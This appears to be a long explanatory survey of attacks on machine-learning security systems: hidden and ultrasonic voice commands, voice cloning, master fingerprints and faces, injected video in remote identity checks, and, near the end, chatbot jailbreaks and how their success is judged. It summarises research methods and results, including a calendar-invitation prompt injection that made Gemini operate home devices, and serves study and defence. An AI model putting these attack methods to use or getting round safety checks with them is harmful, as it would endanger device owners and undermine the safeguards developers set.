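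The white-box attack gave much stronger results on an easier target. It targeted CMU Sphinx, an open-source speech recogniser whose internals the researchers knew, and did not start from a spoken command. The researchers translated the target phrase into phonemes and used gradients to build, slice by slice, a sound that Sphinx would match to those phonemes. They gave each phoneme about four slices instead of the dozen or so in normal speech. Sphinx is fairly insensitive to how long a phoneme lasts, but people find speech with such short phonemes very hard to follow.

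At first these sounds worked only when given to Sphinx directly as audio files. To make them work through a loudspeaker, the researchers played each candidate aloud, recorded it, measured how the recording differed from what they wanted and corrected the sound. One command took 32 hours of computing. Sphinx then transcribed it correctly 82 of the 100 times it was played, from half a metre away in a quiet room. Only one of 377 human transcriptions of such commands had the right meaning. When the researchers placed a garbled command between two spoken phrases, only 24% of listeners tried to write it down.

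Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith (2018), in *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant*, tried an attack that needs no signal processing. They replaced the opening consonants of the words in a command to make rhyming nonsense, discarded any results that were real words, and had a speech synthesiser read the rest. "Hey Google, turn on light" became "tay dooble surn zhon yight".

Like the image classifiers that assigned static to a class, Google Assistant had no reliable way to treat an input as meaningless. When someone said "voo terg spron" to it three times, it transcribed the phrase as "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom". The language model can also help the attacker, because once the assistant has mistaken one nonsense word for the start of a command, the model assigns a higher probability to the words that usually come next.

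Bispham and colleagues needed around 2,000 attempts with audio files to find 15 nonsense commands that worked. They combined these with 15 nonsense versions of the wake phrase and played all 225 combinations from a phone to a microphone. Four triggered an action, but they did not work reliably when repeated. Of the 17 listeners who heard the successful clips, three recognised one command and none recognised the wake phrase. These results show that such phrases exist, but an attacker who had to rely on one would do badly.

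### Commands above the range of hearing

Song and Mittal (2017), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, attacked the microphone instead of the recogniser. An ideal microphone would produce a voltage strictly proportional to the incoming sound $s$. A real one also adds a small term that depends on the square of the sound:

$$\text{output} \approx G_1 s + G_2 s^2$$

Here $G_1$ and $G_2$ are constants of the microphone and its amplifier. The squared term creates frequencies that the original sound did not contain. For example, if somebody plays two inaudible tones at 25 and 30 kHz, the squared term includes an audible tone at the difference, 5 kHz.

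An attacker can use this to deliver a whole sentence. Write $v(t)$ for the recorded command and $f_c$ for an ultrasonic carrier frequency, which was 30 kHz in these experiments. Up to scaling, the attacker plays

$$s(t) = (1 + v(t))\cos(2\pi f_c t)$$

All the frequencies in this signal are too high to hear. Squaring it gives $(1+v)^2$ multiplied by $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\cos(4\pi f_c t))$. The microphone's filter removes the part around 60 kHz, along with the original ultrasound, and leaves

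$$\frac{G_2}{2}\left(1 + 2v(t) + v(t)^2\right)$$

The middle term is the spoken command, and the last term adds some distortion. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) gives the same expression for what the target's microphone picks up.

Song and Mittal used a laptop, a household amplifier and a small loudspeaker for high frequencies. From three metres away, an Android phone obeyed "OK Google, turn on airplane mode" in all 50 attempts. An Echo at two metres obeyed "Alexa, add milk to my shopping list" in 40 of 50. They attribute the Echo's shorter range to the plastic over its microphone. At about half the power, the range fell to 2.2 metres for the phone and 1.5 metres for the Echo. A more accurate recogniser would not help, because it would still receive something close to a normal recording of a normal command.

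Later work has mainly looked for better ways to deliver the ultrasound. *SUAD* (2025) mentions an earlier system that reached 7.6 metres by spreading the command across several loudspeakers, but needed a clear line to the target. Its own attack sends the signal from a transmitter hidden under a table, through the tabletop. The paper also proposes a defence that uses inaudible signals to disrupt such commands without affecting normal speech.

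### A retest on commercial products

Manufacturers often update assistants, so an attack from 2016 may no longer work. In 2023, Wang and colleagues replayed several published attacks to cloud speech services as audio files and to devices through a loudspeaker. One attack used the garbled commands of Carlini and colleagues. Another, from *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019), distorts a command by simple means, such as reversing it in very short slices, and needs no knowledge of the recogniser. The other two attacks below are Devil's Whisper, which hides a command in music, and SMACK, which changes the rhythm and intonation of an ordinary sentence until a recogniser transcribes it as a different one. The figures are successes out of ten.

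| Attack | Google's cloud service | Google Home | Echo | Siri | Bixby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled commands | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed slices | 9 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Devil's Whisper | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SMACK | 8 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The first column shows that speech recognition was still vulnerable to garbled speech. To explain why the devices resisted, Wang and colleagues point to the loss of quality as sound travels through the air, and to the fact that assistants ignore noisy audio to avoid waking by accident. None of the garbled wake phrases from the 2016 method worked, and assistants don't act on a command without a wake phrase. Much of the protection therefore seems to be a side effect of preventing accidental waking.

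A device that resists all ten attempts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The retest also left out ultrasound and a promising attack from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), which blended commands into other audio without sending the target any trial inputs. Played through the air, these commands worked 52% of the time on average across five assistants, including Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa on an Echo. Volunteers recognised 6.4% of them after one hearing. The retest is therefore good evidence against the older methods but provides little evidence about hidden commands in general.

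After Devil's Whisper failed on every device, Wang and colleagues mixed the plain spoken command into the same music at the same strength, and the assistants recognised it every time.

Newer speech models process sound directly rather than a transcript, so they could in principle notice that a voice comes from the background. In *VoxSafeBench* (2026), GPT-4o-Audio detected background speech in 57.5% of cases but rarely took it into account, while Gemini-3-Pro detected it in 91.5% and usually took it into account. These models also introduce new problems with hidden audio, which fall under assistants that process other people's recordings.

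### When hiding a command is worth the trouble

Gilmer and colleagues use an attack on a voice assistant as an example of one that needs a non-suspicious input, but they point out that this assumes a person whose suspicions matter is present and listening, and that the assistant does not confirm the command aloud. If the attacker doesn't mind the assistant announcing that the front door is open, they have little reason to care how the command sounds, and the attack may count as unconstrained.

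| | The assistant replies aloud | The assistant stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody is listening | The reply gives a hidden command away | Hiding the command helps |
| Nobody is listening | Plain speech is enough | Plain speech is enough |

Research on hidden commands is mostly about the top right cell. In the bottom row, hiding the command makes the attack less reliable, because phones and speakers recognize plain speech better than garbled speech. A burglar who knows that the house is empty has no reason to spend 32 hours of computing on a noise that works four times out of five.

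The top left cell is less clear-cut than the argument suggests. The assistant replies only after it has accepted the command, so a listener who would have interrupted a plain command may be too late to stop a hidden one. People are also used to assistants waking up by mistake, and may blame an unexpected reply on a glitch. An attacker might even begin with a hidden command to turn down the volume. Hidden commands therefore have real advantages, but none of these requires the sound to be a small change to a given recording. Gilmer and colleagues ask how much less suspicious a subtly altered clip would be than a brief burst of noise, and answer that it depends on the surroundings. A strange hiss that would go unnoticed in a workshop could wake somebody in a bedroom.

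Whether anyone hears the command also depends on how the attacker gets sound into the room. A broadcast reaches thousands of homes at once, and people in some of them will be paying attention. One complaint can be enough for the manufacturer to block the recording, so a malicious broadcaster needs to hide the command. Someone who plays a command through an open window, or leaves it on an answering machine that plays messages aloud, can choose a time when the owners are out.

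Malicious software on a computer near the speaker can time its commands even better, because it can use the computer's microphone to wait for silence. *Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants* (He, Kundu and Ahamad, 2024) studies an attacker who plays commands through such a computer. The researchers don't try to make the commands sound natural to people.

Getting sound into the room is often the harder part. Wang and colleagues note that Alexa devices usually stand in private spaces, which makes remote attacks difficult. This is true for a distant stranger with no other access, but most living rooms already contain several loudspeakers that can play sound from outside, including the television's.

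### Defences when nobody is home

An attacker who can choose when to attack can avoid every defence that relies on someone noticing. Carlini and colleagues considered beeps, vibrations and flashing lights that tell the owner when a device accepts a command. They found that cancelling a beep with an opposing sound wave would be nearly impossible, so anyone nearby will hear it. But an alert helps only if somebody is present and can undo the action, and people soon learn to ignore alerts.

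Defences against garbled speech make sense when an attacker has to hide commands from people nearby, but in an empty house the attacker can use plain speech, which these defences are designed to let through. Carlini and colleagues trained a detector that caught 99.8% of their black-box commands and wrongly rejected only 0.2% of normal speech. It caught 69% of their white-box commands, even though it had never been trained on them. They also tried a cruder filter that randomly drops 8% of each recording. It cut the share of garbled sentences that Google's recogniser transcribed correctly from 42% to 27%, and lowered the share for normal speech by about one percentage point.

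Speaker verification works even when no one is listening, as long as the attacker cannot produce the owner's voice. He and colleagues tested how hard it is to produce that voice. They cut recordings of people reading unrelated sentences into diphones, pieces that run from the middle of one phoneme to the middle of the next. Then they joined the pieces into new commands, such as requests to make a bank payment or unlock a car. The technique is old, needs no large model, and leaves audible joins.

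Alexa understood 169 of 180 commands, which were joined from pieces of speech to form nine sentences in each of 20 voices. It also gives app developers a score for how well a voice matches a user's profile, with four levels from 0 to 300. The commands reached 300 for 19 of the 20 profiles. Half of the commands succeeded when the attacker had only 30 seconds of the victim's speech, and 80% did with four minutes. The researchers filled in missing pieces with speech from another person of the same sex.

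The experiment was easier than a real attack in two ways. He and colleagues fed the audio to Alexa digitally instead of playing it through the air, and they set up the victims' profiles with a speech synthesiser instead of real people. However, the defence also did poorly in one of their control tests, which involved no imitation. When they used a different person's voice of the same sex, Alexa still gave a score of 200 or 300 in 53 of 180 pairings. A few voices matched many profiles, a problem that also affects face and fingerprint checks. Amazon does not claim that this score is a biometric test of identity, and an app that treats it as one relies on it too heavily.

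Stricter voice checks are better at rejecting cloned voices. Wang and colleagues cloned the voices of ten volunteers and tried to wake locked phones. Clones made from a short recording never woke Siri or Bixby. Even with the best cloning service, which needed more than 20 recordings of each person, at least half of the cloned samples failed. The researchers suspect that checking a fixed wake phrase captures a person's way of speaking as well as the voice. But an attacker who gets several attempts needs only one sample to work. The strictness also has a drawback, because Siri and Bixby were the hardest to wake in a noisy room.

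Voice cloning has become a more serious threat since then. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), voice clones from three systems often passed a leading verification model with a false acceptance rate of 0.01%. That rate covers only strangers speaking in their own voices, whereas an attacker can submit any audio.

A further check, called liveness detection, tries to distinguish live speech from sound played through a loudspeaker. It would stop television advertisements, recordings and cloned voices, whether or not anybody is home. Wang and colleagues tested a detector named Void, which let through 26% of simple replays and rejected 23% of live speech. An owner whose speaker ignored nearly one command in four would probably switch the detector off. According to He and colleagues, voice assistants were not using liveness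 detection in 2024. With newer speech models, the operator's instructions can also make some difference. In *AudioTrust* (2025), most models resisted cloned voices better when given strict instructions about opening a door than when asked only to wake the assistant.

If a voice assistant always confirms a command by asking "Are you sure?", an attacker can leave a pause in the recording and then add "yes". A random challenge, such as a request to repeat a particular word, would defeat any recording made in advance, because it couldn't contain the right answer. It would not defeat software that can hear the question through a microphone and generate a reply. Carlini and colleagues looked at spoken puzzles that websites used to tell people from programs, but in 2016 Google's own speech recogniser perfectly transcribed more than two thirds of the puzzles from Google's reCaptcha and more than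 half of those from a rival.

A PIN is the only one of these checks that makes the attacker guess blindly. With three attempts at a random four-digit code, the attacker has a 0.03% chance of success, however good the attack audio is. But owners have to say the code aloud, so software already listening in the room can record it and play it back later. Because the recording is in the owner's voice, it would also get past a voice check. A confirmation on the owner's phone avoids this because it is not spoken, but it removes much of the convenience of voice control.

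The remaining option is to limit what a voice command can do. A false command to play jazz is a nuisance, and the owner can undo it in seconds. Even physical effects can be fairly harmless. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes how text in calendar invitations made Google's Gemini open windows and switch on a boiler, and rates the operational impact as minor because the owner can easily reverse it. False commands to make payments or unlock doors are more serious because the loss may be complete before anybody gets home. An owner who doesn't let the speaker control the front door lock prevents false commands from unlocking it, whether they come from a cloned voice, an ultrasonic transmitter or someone shouting from outside.

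## Face and fingerprint checks on phones and at doors

Someone who steals a locked phone can work on it in private, so they can press anything against the fingerprint sensor or hold anything up to the camera. The object still has to register on the sensor, though, and the phone allows only a few attempts. An iPhone, for example, asks for the passcode after five failures. This fallback is an abstention, and it prevents the thief from running the thousands of trials that produced the fooling images.

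### How a phone matches a finger or a face

The owner enrols by scanning a finger or face several times. The phone reduces each sample to a template, a short numerical description. A fingerprint template often lists minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. For a face, a neural network computes an embedding, typically a list of 128 or 512 numbers. The network has been trained to place pictures of the same person closer together than pictures of different people. When somebody tries to unlock the phone, software compares the new sample with the stored templates and accepts it if the similarity passes a threshold.

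No threshold separates people perfectly. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of a person with themselves that it wrongly rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the first and raises the second. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal.

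*DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a further weakness of fingerprint sensors on phones. The sensor is too small to capture the whole fingerprint, and owners place their finger slightly differently each time. The phone therefore stores several partial prints and unlocks if a new one matches any of them.

### The chance that a random finger works

Let $p$ be the false match rate for one comparison, $k$ the number of stored partial prints and $a$ the number of attempts. If the comparisons are independent, a random finger gets in with probability

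$$P = 1 - (1-p)^{k a}$$

With a false match rate of 0.1% and 12 stored prints, one attempt succeeds with probability $1 - 0.999^{12}$, or about 1.2%. Five attempts involve 60 comparisons, which raises the chance to $1 - 0.999^{60}$, about 5.8%. Enrolling a second finger doubles the comparisons to 120 and raises the chance to 11.3%.

The comparisons are not independent, because the stored prints show overlapping parts of the same finger. A stranger's finger that fails against one print will probably fail against the others too, which lowers the chance of a match. However the comparisons are related, that chance cannot exceed 60 times 0.1%, or 6%, for a random finger. To beat those odds, a thief needs an input that matches strangers' prints more often than the average finger does.

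Phone makers can also choose a much stricter threshold. Apple puts the chance that a random stranger could unlock a phone at 1 in 50,000 with one enrolled finger and less than 1 in 1,000,000 with a face. At the fingerprint rate, five attempts have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the same as one guess at a four-digit PIN.

### Fingerprints made to match many people

Bontrager and colleagues wanted to make a single image that would match as many people as possible. They trained two networks on real fingerprints. One, the generator, turns a list of 100 numbers into an image, and the other learns to tell those images from real prints. The generator improves until its images have convincing ridges. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the best 100 numbers, scoring each candidate by how many people's stored prints it matched in VeriFinger, a commercial fingerprint matcher.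 Each search ran for three days.

The target data came from a capacitive sensor, the kind that phones used, and contained 12 partial prints from each of 720 people. The search used data from half of the people, and the researchers tested the finished prints on the other half. The table compares these results with the formula for a random finger, for one attempt against 12 stored prints.

| False match rate per comparison | Random finger | Evolved print |
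|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.4% | 76.67% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 22.50% |
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.11% |

At the middle setting, the evolved print does about 19 times better than a random finger. The thief can run the search beforehand on other people's prints, so it needs no information about the victim and uses up none of the attempts allowed on the victim's device.

When Bontrager and colleagues gave the matchers random noise, the software found no minutiae in it. Noise is therefore a poor choice here, although the attacker is free to submit it. The attacker lost little by restricting the search to images that look like fingerprints, and the restriction made the search manageable.

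The prints worked less well on matchers other than VeriFinger. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the print evolved on capacitive data matched 2.78% of people on one other matcher and 3.61% on another. Bontrager and colleagues describe the first result as around 30 times better than an average fingerprint, but their comparison gives the evolved print 12 chances to match each person and the average fingerprint only one. A random finger with 12 chances matches 1.2% of people, so the evolved print did only two to three times better. A print evolved from inked fingerprints gave more varied results, matching 23.06% of people on the first matcher and 0.83% on the second.

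An attacker who gets several attempts needs a different print for each one. An earlier set of five synthetic templates, which Bontrager and colleagues use for comparison, matched 30.69% of people at the 0.1% rate, while five random fingers matched 5.8%. The templates were lists of minutiae rather than images, so a thief could not have printed them directly.

In *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints* (2022), Charity, Memon and colleagues evolved sets of up to ten fingerprint images. One method removes everyone already matched before searching for the next print. The other rewards a print for matching a different group of people than the prints already in the set do. The sets matched 33.11% and 40.86% of people the search had not seen, while a single evolved print matched 17.92%. Ten random prints from the generator matched 6.75%. The formula predicts 11.3% for ten attempts, so the assumption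 of independence does seem to overstate the chance of a match.

All of these attacks used digital images, and none tested a silicone cast of a print on a phone. The thresholds matter even more, because Apple's figure of 1 in 50,000 for a whole finger is about 60 times stricter than the threshold in the last row of the table, and even there the best print matched only about one person in 90.

### Master faces

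Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, applied the same idea to faces. They used StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic portraits from 512 numbers, and evolved those numbers so that the portrait would match as many people as possible. During the search, they trained a small second network to predict which candidates were worth testing.

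The targets were 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of press photographs. In one experiment, the researchers evolved a single face using about 70% of these people and tested it on the others, matching 16.60% of them on the recognition model FaceNet, 17.60% on SphereFace and 21.56% on Dlib. They then built sets of nine faces, each face aimed at the people the earlier ones missed. Together, the nine matched 43.82% of the whole collection on FaceNet, 44.15% on SphereFace and 63.92% on Dlib.

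For FaceNet and SphereFace, the threshold gave a false match rate of about 0.1%, so nine random faces would together match about 0.9% of people. The Dlib figure is less comparable because it uses that model's own recommended threshold. The results for nine faces also somewhat overstate the attack's success, because Shmelkin and colleagues measured them on the same people they had used in the search.

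Master faces seem to exist because recognition models spread people unevenly through embedding space. In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) mapped several models' embeddings and found crowded regions, where a single face is close to many people's. Their eight main master faces were all male, and most were children or old men. The training data contained few children or old people, so the models probably distinguished them poorly. Searching with only women's photographs produced female master faces.

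### Whether master faces work on other systems

A thief rarely knows exactly which model a lock uses. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues tested master faces evolved on one model and one database, and counted an attack as successful if the master face matched people more often than ordinary strangers did. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 12 cases when the attacker knew both the target's model and its database, but in only 1 of 48 when the model's design, its training data and the enrolled people were all unfamiliar.

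*On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) tested the published images from both research groups on six newer models. At a false match rate of 0.1%, which the EU's border agency recommends as an upper limit, each image matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people on average. The similarity scores were much like those between ordinary strangers. This held even for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a dataset both groups had used in their searches, so the attack seems to have failed because of the change of model rather than of people.

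They also argue that the problem should shrink as models improve. Even if a model separates everybody perfectly, so that no two people match each other, a master face can still match several people whose embeddings lie around it in different directions. But as embeddings get longer, the number of people who fit into the whole space grows exponentially, while the number who fit around one master face grows only polynomially. With hundreds of dimensions, the share of people that one face can match becomes negligible.

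This argument has two weak points. Terhörst and colleagues solved the problem for 3 to 10 dimensions and extrapolated to 512, and they advise readers to trust only the rough magnitude of the result. More importantly, the calculation assumes perfect separation, which rules out the crowded regions that master faces exploit. It therefore describes an ideal model, and the security of a real model depends on how far it falls short of that ideal.

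In a follow-up, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf (2022) evolved new faces directly against three newer models that Terhörst and colleagues had found resistant to the old images. Nine faces matched 6% to 9% of people, compared with at least 44% on the older models. The rate on the newer models is still seven to ten times what nine random faces would achieve. Better models have greatly weakened the attack, but an attacker with a copy of the target model still has an advantage.

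### Random numbers instead of faces

Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, studied an attacker who bypasses the sensor and sends random numbers straight to the matching software. Unlike a master face or master print, these inputs are not designed to look like a face or fingerprint. The numbers may stand for the pixels of an image or for features, the shorter list of numbers that the system would normally compute from the image. The software answers only "accept" or "reject".

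The false match rate does not necessarily give an attacker's chance of success, as a toy example from the paper shows. Suppose a system uses a single feature between 0 and 1. All the owner's samples lie below 0.5 and everybody else's lie above it, so a classifier puts its boundary at 0.5. The classifier makes no errors on real people, so its false match rate is zero, but it accepts half of all random numbers between 0 and 1.

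Write $f$ for the classifier. The two quantities differ in where the input $x$ comes from:

$$\text{false match rate} = \Pr_{x \,\sim\, \text{other people}}[f(x) = \text{accept}]$$

$$\text{random acceptance rate} = \Pr_{x \,\sim\, \text{uniform}}[f(x) = \text{accept}]$$

The second is the share of the space of possible inputs that the system accepts. As with image classifiers and static, training does not penalise a classifier for assigning regions without examples to the owner.

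Zhao and colleagues rebuilt 16 systems by combining four types of classifier with four kinds of data: faces, voices, walking patterns and swipes on a touchscreen. They trained a separate classifier for each user and tested it on a million random feature lists. The average random acceptance rate was higher than the equal error rate in 9 of the 16 systems. For faces, the type of classifier made an enormous difference:

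| Classifier for face features | Error rate on real people | Random features accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 5% | 15% |
| Radial support vector machine | 4% | 1% |
| Random forest | 3% | 78% |
| Neural network | 9.5% | 10% |

The most accurate system on real people was also by far the easiest to enter with random numbers. An attacker would need fewer than two attempts on average. The owner's own samples occupied only about $10^{-98}$ of the space, so nearly all of the region the system accepted was empty. Averages can also hide the most vulnerable users. One voice system accepted 1% of random inputs overall but nearly all of them for one person. In simulations, people whose own samples varied a lot had the largest acceptance regions.

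Random pixels gave different results from random features. The random forest accepted only 2% of noise images, while the linear classifier accepted 12%, more than twice its error rate. The network that computes face features gives all noise images similar features. By the paper's volume figures, each feature varied over roughly 17% of its range for noise images and 66% for photographs of one person. A given user's classifier therefore probably accepts either most noise images or hardly any, so a thief whose first noise image fails gains little by trying another.

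These results apply mainly to systems that train a classifier for each user. A matcher that measures the distance to a stored template accepts only a small region around it. Zhao and colleagues tested such a matcher on simulated data, and it accepted almost no random inputs, although it made more errors on real users. The face models in the master-face experiments also measure distance, so random inputs will not work against them and an attacker has to find the crowded regions.

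Zhao and colleagues repaired the trained classifiers by generating noise around each user's features and training the classifier to reject it. The random forest for faces then accepted practically no random features and made no more errors than before. In 14 of the 16 systems, the random acceptance rate fell below the error rate. Noise images still got through until the researchers added examples of them to the training data. As with the extra class for fooling images, the training helps against the kind of meaningless input it includes. The tests again used random inputs, so they do not show how the repaired systems would perform against an attacker who searches for inputs they accept.

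### A mask for a phone

The thief with the stolen phone can't send numbers directly to the matching software and has to get past the sensor. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues printed their master faces on plain and photographic paper and displayed them on a laptop. The copies generally still matched strangers as the originals had, but the systems they tested had no detector for printed or displayed faces.

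Apple's Face ID, introduced with the iPhone X in 2017, is harder to fool because it also measures depth, which a sheet of paper lacks. About a week after the phone went on sale, the Vietnamese security company Bkav showed a mask unlocking one. The mask had a 3D-printed frame, a silicone nose, and flat printed images of the eyes and mouth. Bkav put the cost of the materials at about $150. Gilmer and colleagues cite the demonstration as a successful attack on Face ID.

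No one would have mistaken this mask for a living person, but on a stolen phone that did not matter. The attack was unconstrained in that sense, though Bkav needed a detailed scan of the owner's face to build the mask, which copied one person and did not exploit any crowded region. A thief who knows whose phone it is would probably do better with such a copy than with a master face, because the copy does not depend on luck.

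Friedlander and colleagues also tried 3D master faces, using a network that estimates a face's shape from a single flat image. Nine of these faces matched 40% to 50% of people on two recognition systems. The test included only 116 people, and the thresholds were loose, with false match rates of 3.6% and 0.9%. At those rates, nine random faces would already match about 28% and 8% of people. They fed the depth data to the systems digitally, so they did not show that a mask made this way would work.

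### Doors with and without a guard

A door system may compare a visitor with many people instead of one. If it checks each face against 500 employees at a false match rate of 0.1%, a random stranger matches at least one of them with probability $1 - 0.999^{500}$, about 39%, and any match opens the door. At a false match rate of one in a million, the probability falls to 0.05%. Requiring a badge first avoids the problem, because the system then compares the visitor only with the badge's owner.

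At an unguarded door, as with the phone, an attacker can hold up a printed master face or wear a crude mask. A guard would notice either one, so the input must be non-suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues expect an attacker who must impersonate an authorised person to prefer a high-quality prosthetic disguise that fools both the guard and the camera. Such a disguise is also a good attack on a door that uses no machine learning.

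Nazari, Branco and Jourdan (2023), in *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems*, came closer to a master face that could get past a guard. The attacker chooses a photograph of any person, and their program changes it slightly. Nine versions, which look identical to a casual observer, together matched between 57% and 58.5% of identities on FaceNet, more than the nine evolved faces of Shmelkin and colleagues. The attack required full knowledge of the model, and the changes exist only as pixel values. An attacker at a door would have to reproduce them on skin, perhaps with make-up, and keep them effective as the light and angle change.

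The task is easier for people whom a face recognition system is meant to keep out. Nazari and colleagues mention a company that allegedly used face recognition to bar a lawyer from its venues because her firm represented clients suing it. She would only have to avoid a match, and looking like almost anyone else would be enough. The false match rate does not measure how often this attack succeeds. A scarf and sunglasses may defeat the camera, so security depends on a guard who insists on seeing uncovered faces.

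### Video that bypasses the camera

Banks and public agencies increasingly check identity remotely. A customer photographs an identity document and films their own face, and software compares the two. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's output with a prepared file or a live stream from other software. This differs from a presentation attack, in which the attacker shows something to a real camera.

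Injection removes the physical limits that protect a phone. The attacker does not need paper, silicone or a depth mask, and the software receives every pixel as the attacker intended. This includes the subtle changes described by Nazari and colleagues, which would be hard to wear in person. Their paper gives the example of a wanted criminal who applies for a licence online with a picture that looks like the criminal to a human reviewer but that the software matches to somebody else.

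Some systems may accept face features instead of an image. Zhao and colleagues point out that a service can save bandwidth and protect privacy by having the customer's device compute the features, called an embedding, and send only those. An attacker who controls the device can then send any embedding. Shmelkin and colleagues grouped the embeddings of their 5,749 people into nine clusters, and the nine central points matched about 92% of the people on Dlib. When they tried to turn those points back into pictures, the best one matched only about 2%, and Dlib recognised just two of the nine as faces. A service that accepts embeddings therefore loses the protection that requiring an image provides.

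Many remote checks require the customer to turn their head or follow a light, to show that a live person is present. Shmelkin and colleagues suggest that an attacker could pass such tests by animating a master face with deepfake software, though they did not try it. An attacker who has chosen a victim does not need a master face and can animate the victim's photograph instead.

Official guidance now treats injection as a separate threat. NIST's digital identity guidelines, revised in 2025, require services that verify identity remotely to guard against injected and forged media as well as detect masks and photographs. A 2024 European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, sets out how to evaluate defences against injection. These defences mainly need to establish that the video came from a real camera during the session. A better face matcher cannot do this, because a good deepfake of the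 right person should match.

Limits on attempts are also weaker online. A thief with one phone has five attempts, but an online attacker can try one image on each of 10,000 accounts without triggering a lockout on any of them. At a false match rate of 0.1%, a random face would match about ten account holders. An old master face would match about 31 at 0.31%, the highest rate that Terhörst and colleagues measured for those faces. To detect this attack, the service has to count failures across all accounts and check whether the same face keeps appearing under different names.

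## Chatbots and prompts of any form

An online identity check at least expects something that looks like a face, whereas a chatbot accepts any text. Behind the chatbot is a large language model, a network that works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, the model assigns a probability to every possible first token of the reply, picks one, and then does the same for the next. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the probability of a whole reply $y_1, \dots, y_T$ as a product:

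$$f(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} f(y_t \mid y_{t-1}, \dots, y_1, x)$$

Since the choice of each token is usually partly random, the same prompt may get a refusal once and an answer the next time.

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer such a request anyway. The user writes the whole prompt, which doesn't have to resemble an existing input or deceive anybody, so it can be as long or as strange as the user likes. This makes the user an unconstrained attacker, unlike somebody who controls only part of the input, such as an email that an assistant reads for its owner.

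Unlike the phone thief, who only needs the lock to open, the user needs a jailbreak that produces a usable answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, some jailbreaks cut a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. Others lowered the score less, and Anthropic expects attackers to find jailbreaks that preserve more of the model's ability.

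### A rule with no original to protect

Rando and colleagues explain why the limits used for images don't carry over to chatbots. An image classifier should return the right label for every image $x'$:

$$f(x') = y(x') \quad \text{for every } x' \in X$$

The right label $y(x')$ depends on the image, and the limit on the attacker's changes is there to keep it fixed.

A safety rule for a chatbot has a different form. Write $H$ for the set of forbidden replies. The rule is then

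$$f(x') \notin H \quad \text{for every } x' \in X$$

Whether an attack on a chatbot succeeds does not depend on a right answer $y$. If the chatbot is forbidden to give instructions for a bomb, the rule applies whatever the user typed. There is no original prompt to measure a distance from, so there is no natural limit on which prompts the attacker can submit.

Some input must always open a phone lock, but no input should make a chatbot break a safety rule. Rando and colleagues report that some researchers expect jailbreaks to be easier to prevent than errors on images, because the model only has to avoid certain behaviour altogether. They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, some of them harmless in isolation, so it is hard to define what the model must never do and hard to test that it never does it. The chatbot must also answer some requests to be useful, so it can't follow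 the rule simply by refusing everything.

### Asking the model to repeat a text

The simplest way to break the rule is to ask the model to repeat a harmful text the user has typed. If the model does so, its reply belongs to $H$, but the user has gained nothing. Rando and colleagues use this example to show that researchers can't count every prompt that leads to harmful text as a meaningful attack, and that no universal standard exists for which prompts should count.

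The example also suggests that the rule isn't quite as independent of the input as they claim, because what the user gains depends on what the user supplied. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks takes gain into account. It scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. If the first score is zero, the scoring stops. In one of its examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when supposedly no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

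Other rules depend on who is asking. Breaking into a company's network is usually a crime, but a tester the company has hired may do it as part of the job. An attacker and a tester may send the same prompt. Anthropic expects Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, to block such requests until Anthropic can better restrict them to people it trusts.

Whether a reply is harmful can depend on the date, the user's job and the text the user already has, so Rando and colleagues' statement that "harmful generations should never occur" is too simple for many real rules. Their conclusion about bounds still holds, because none of these factors gives the attacker a prompt to stay close to.

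### Judging success

A program can check whether an image attack succeeded by comparing two labels, but judging a jailbreak requires deciding whether a reply is harmful. People without specialist knowledge struggle to tell, for example, whether instructions for a bomb would work. Early studies searched replies for set phrases. Most studies now use another language model as the judge, and Rando and colleagues point out that this leaves "harmful" undefined and relies on the second model to interpret it. Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even a useless one. A defence that filters replies in much the same way as the judge can also get a near-perfect score while missing the same harmful replies that the judge misses.

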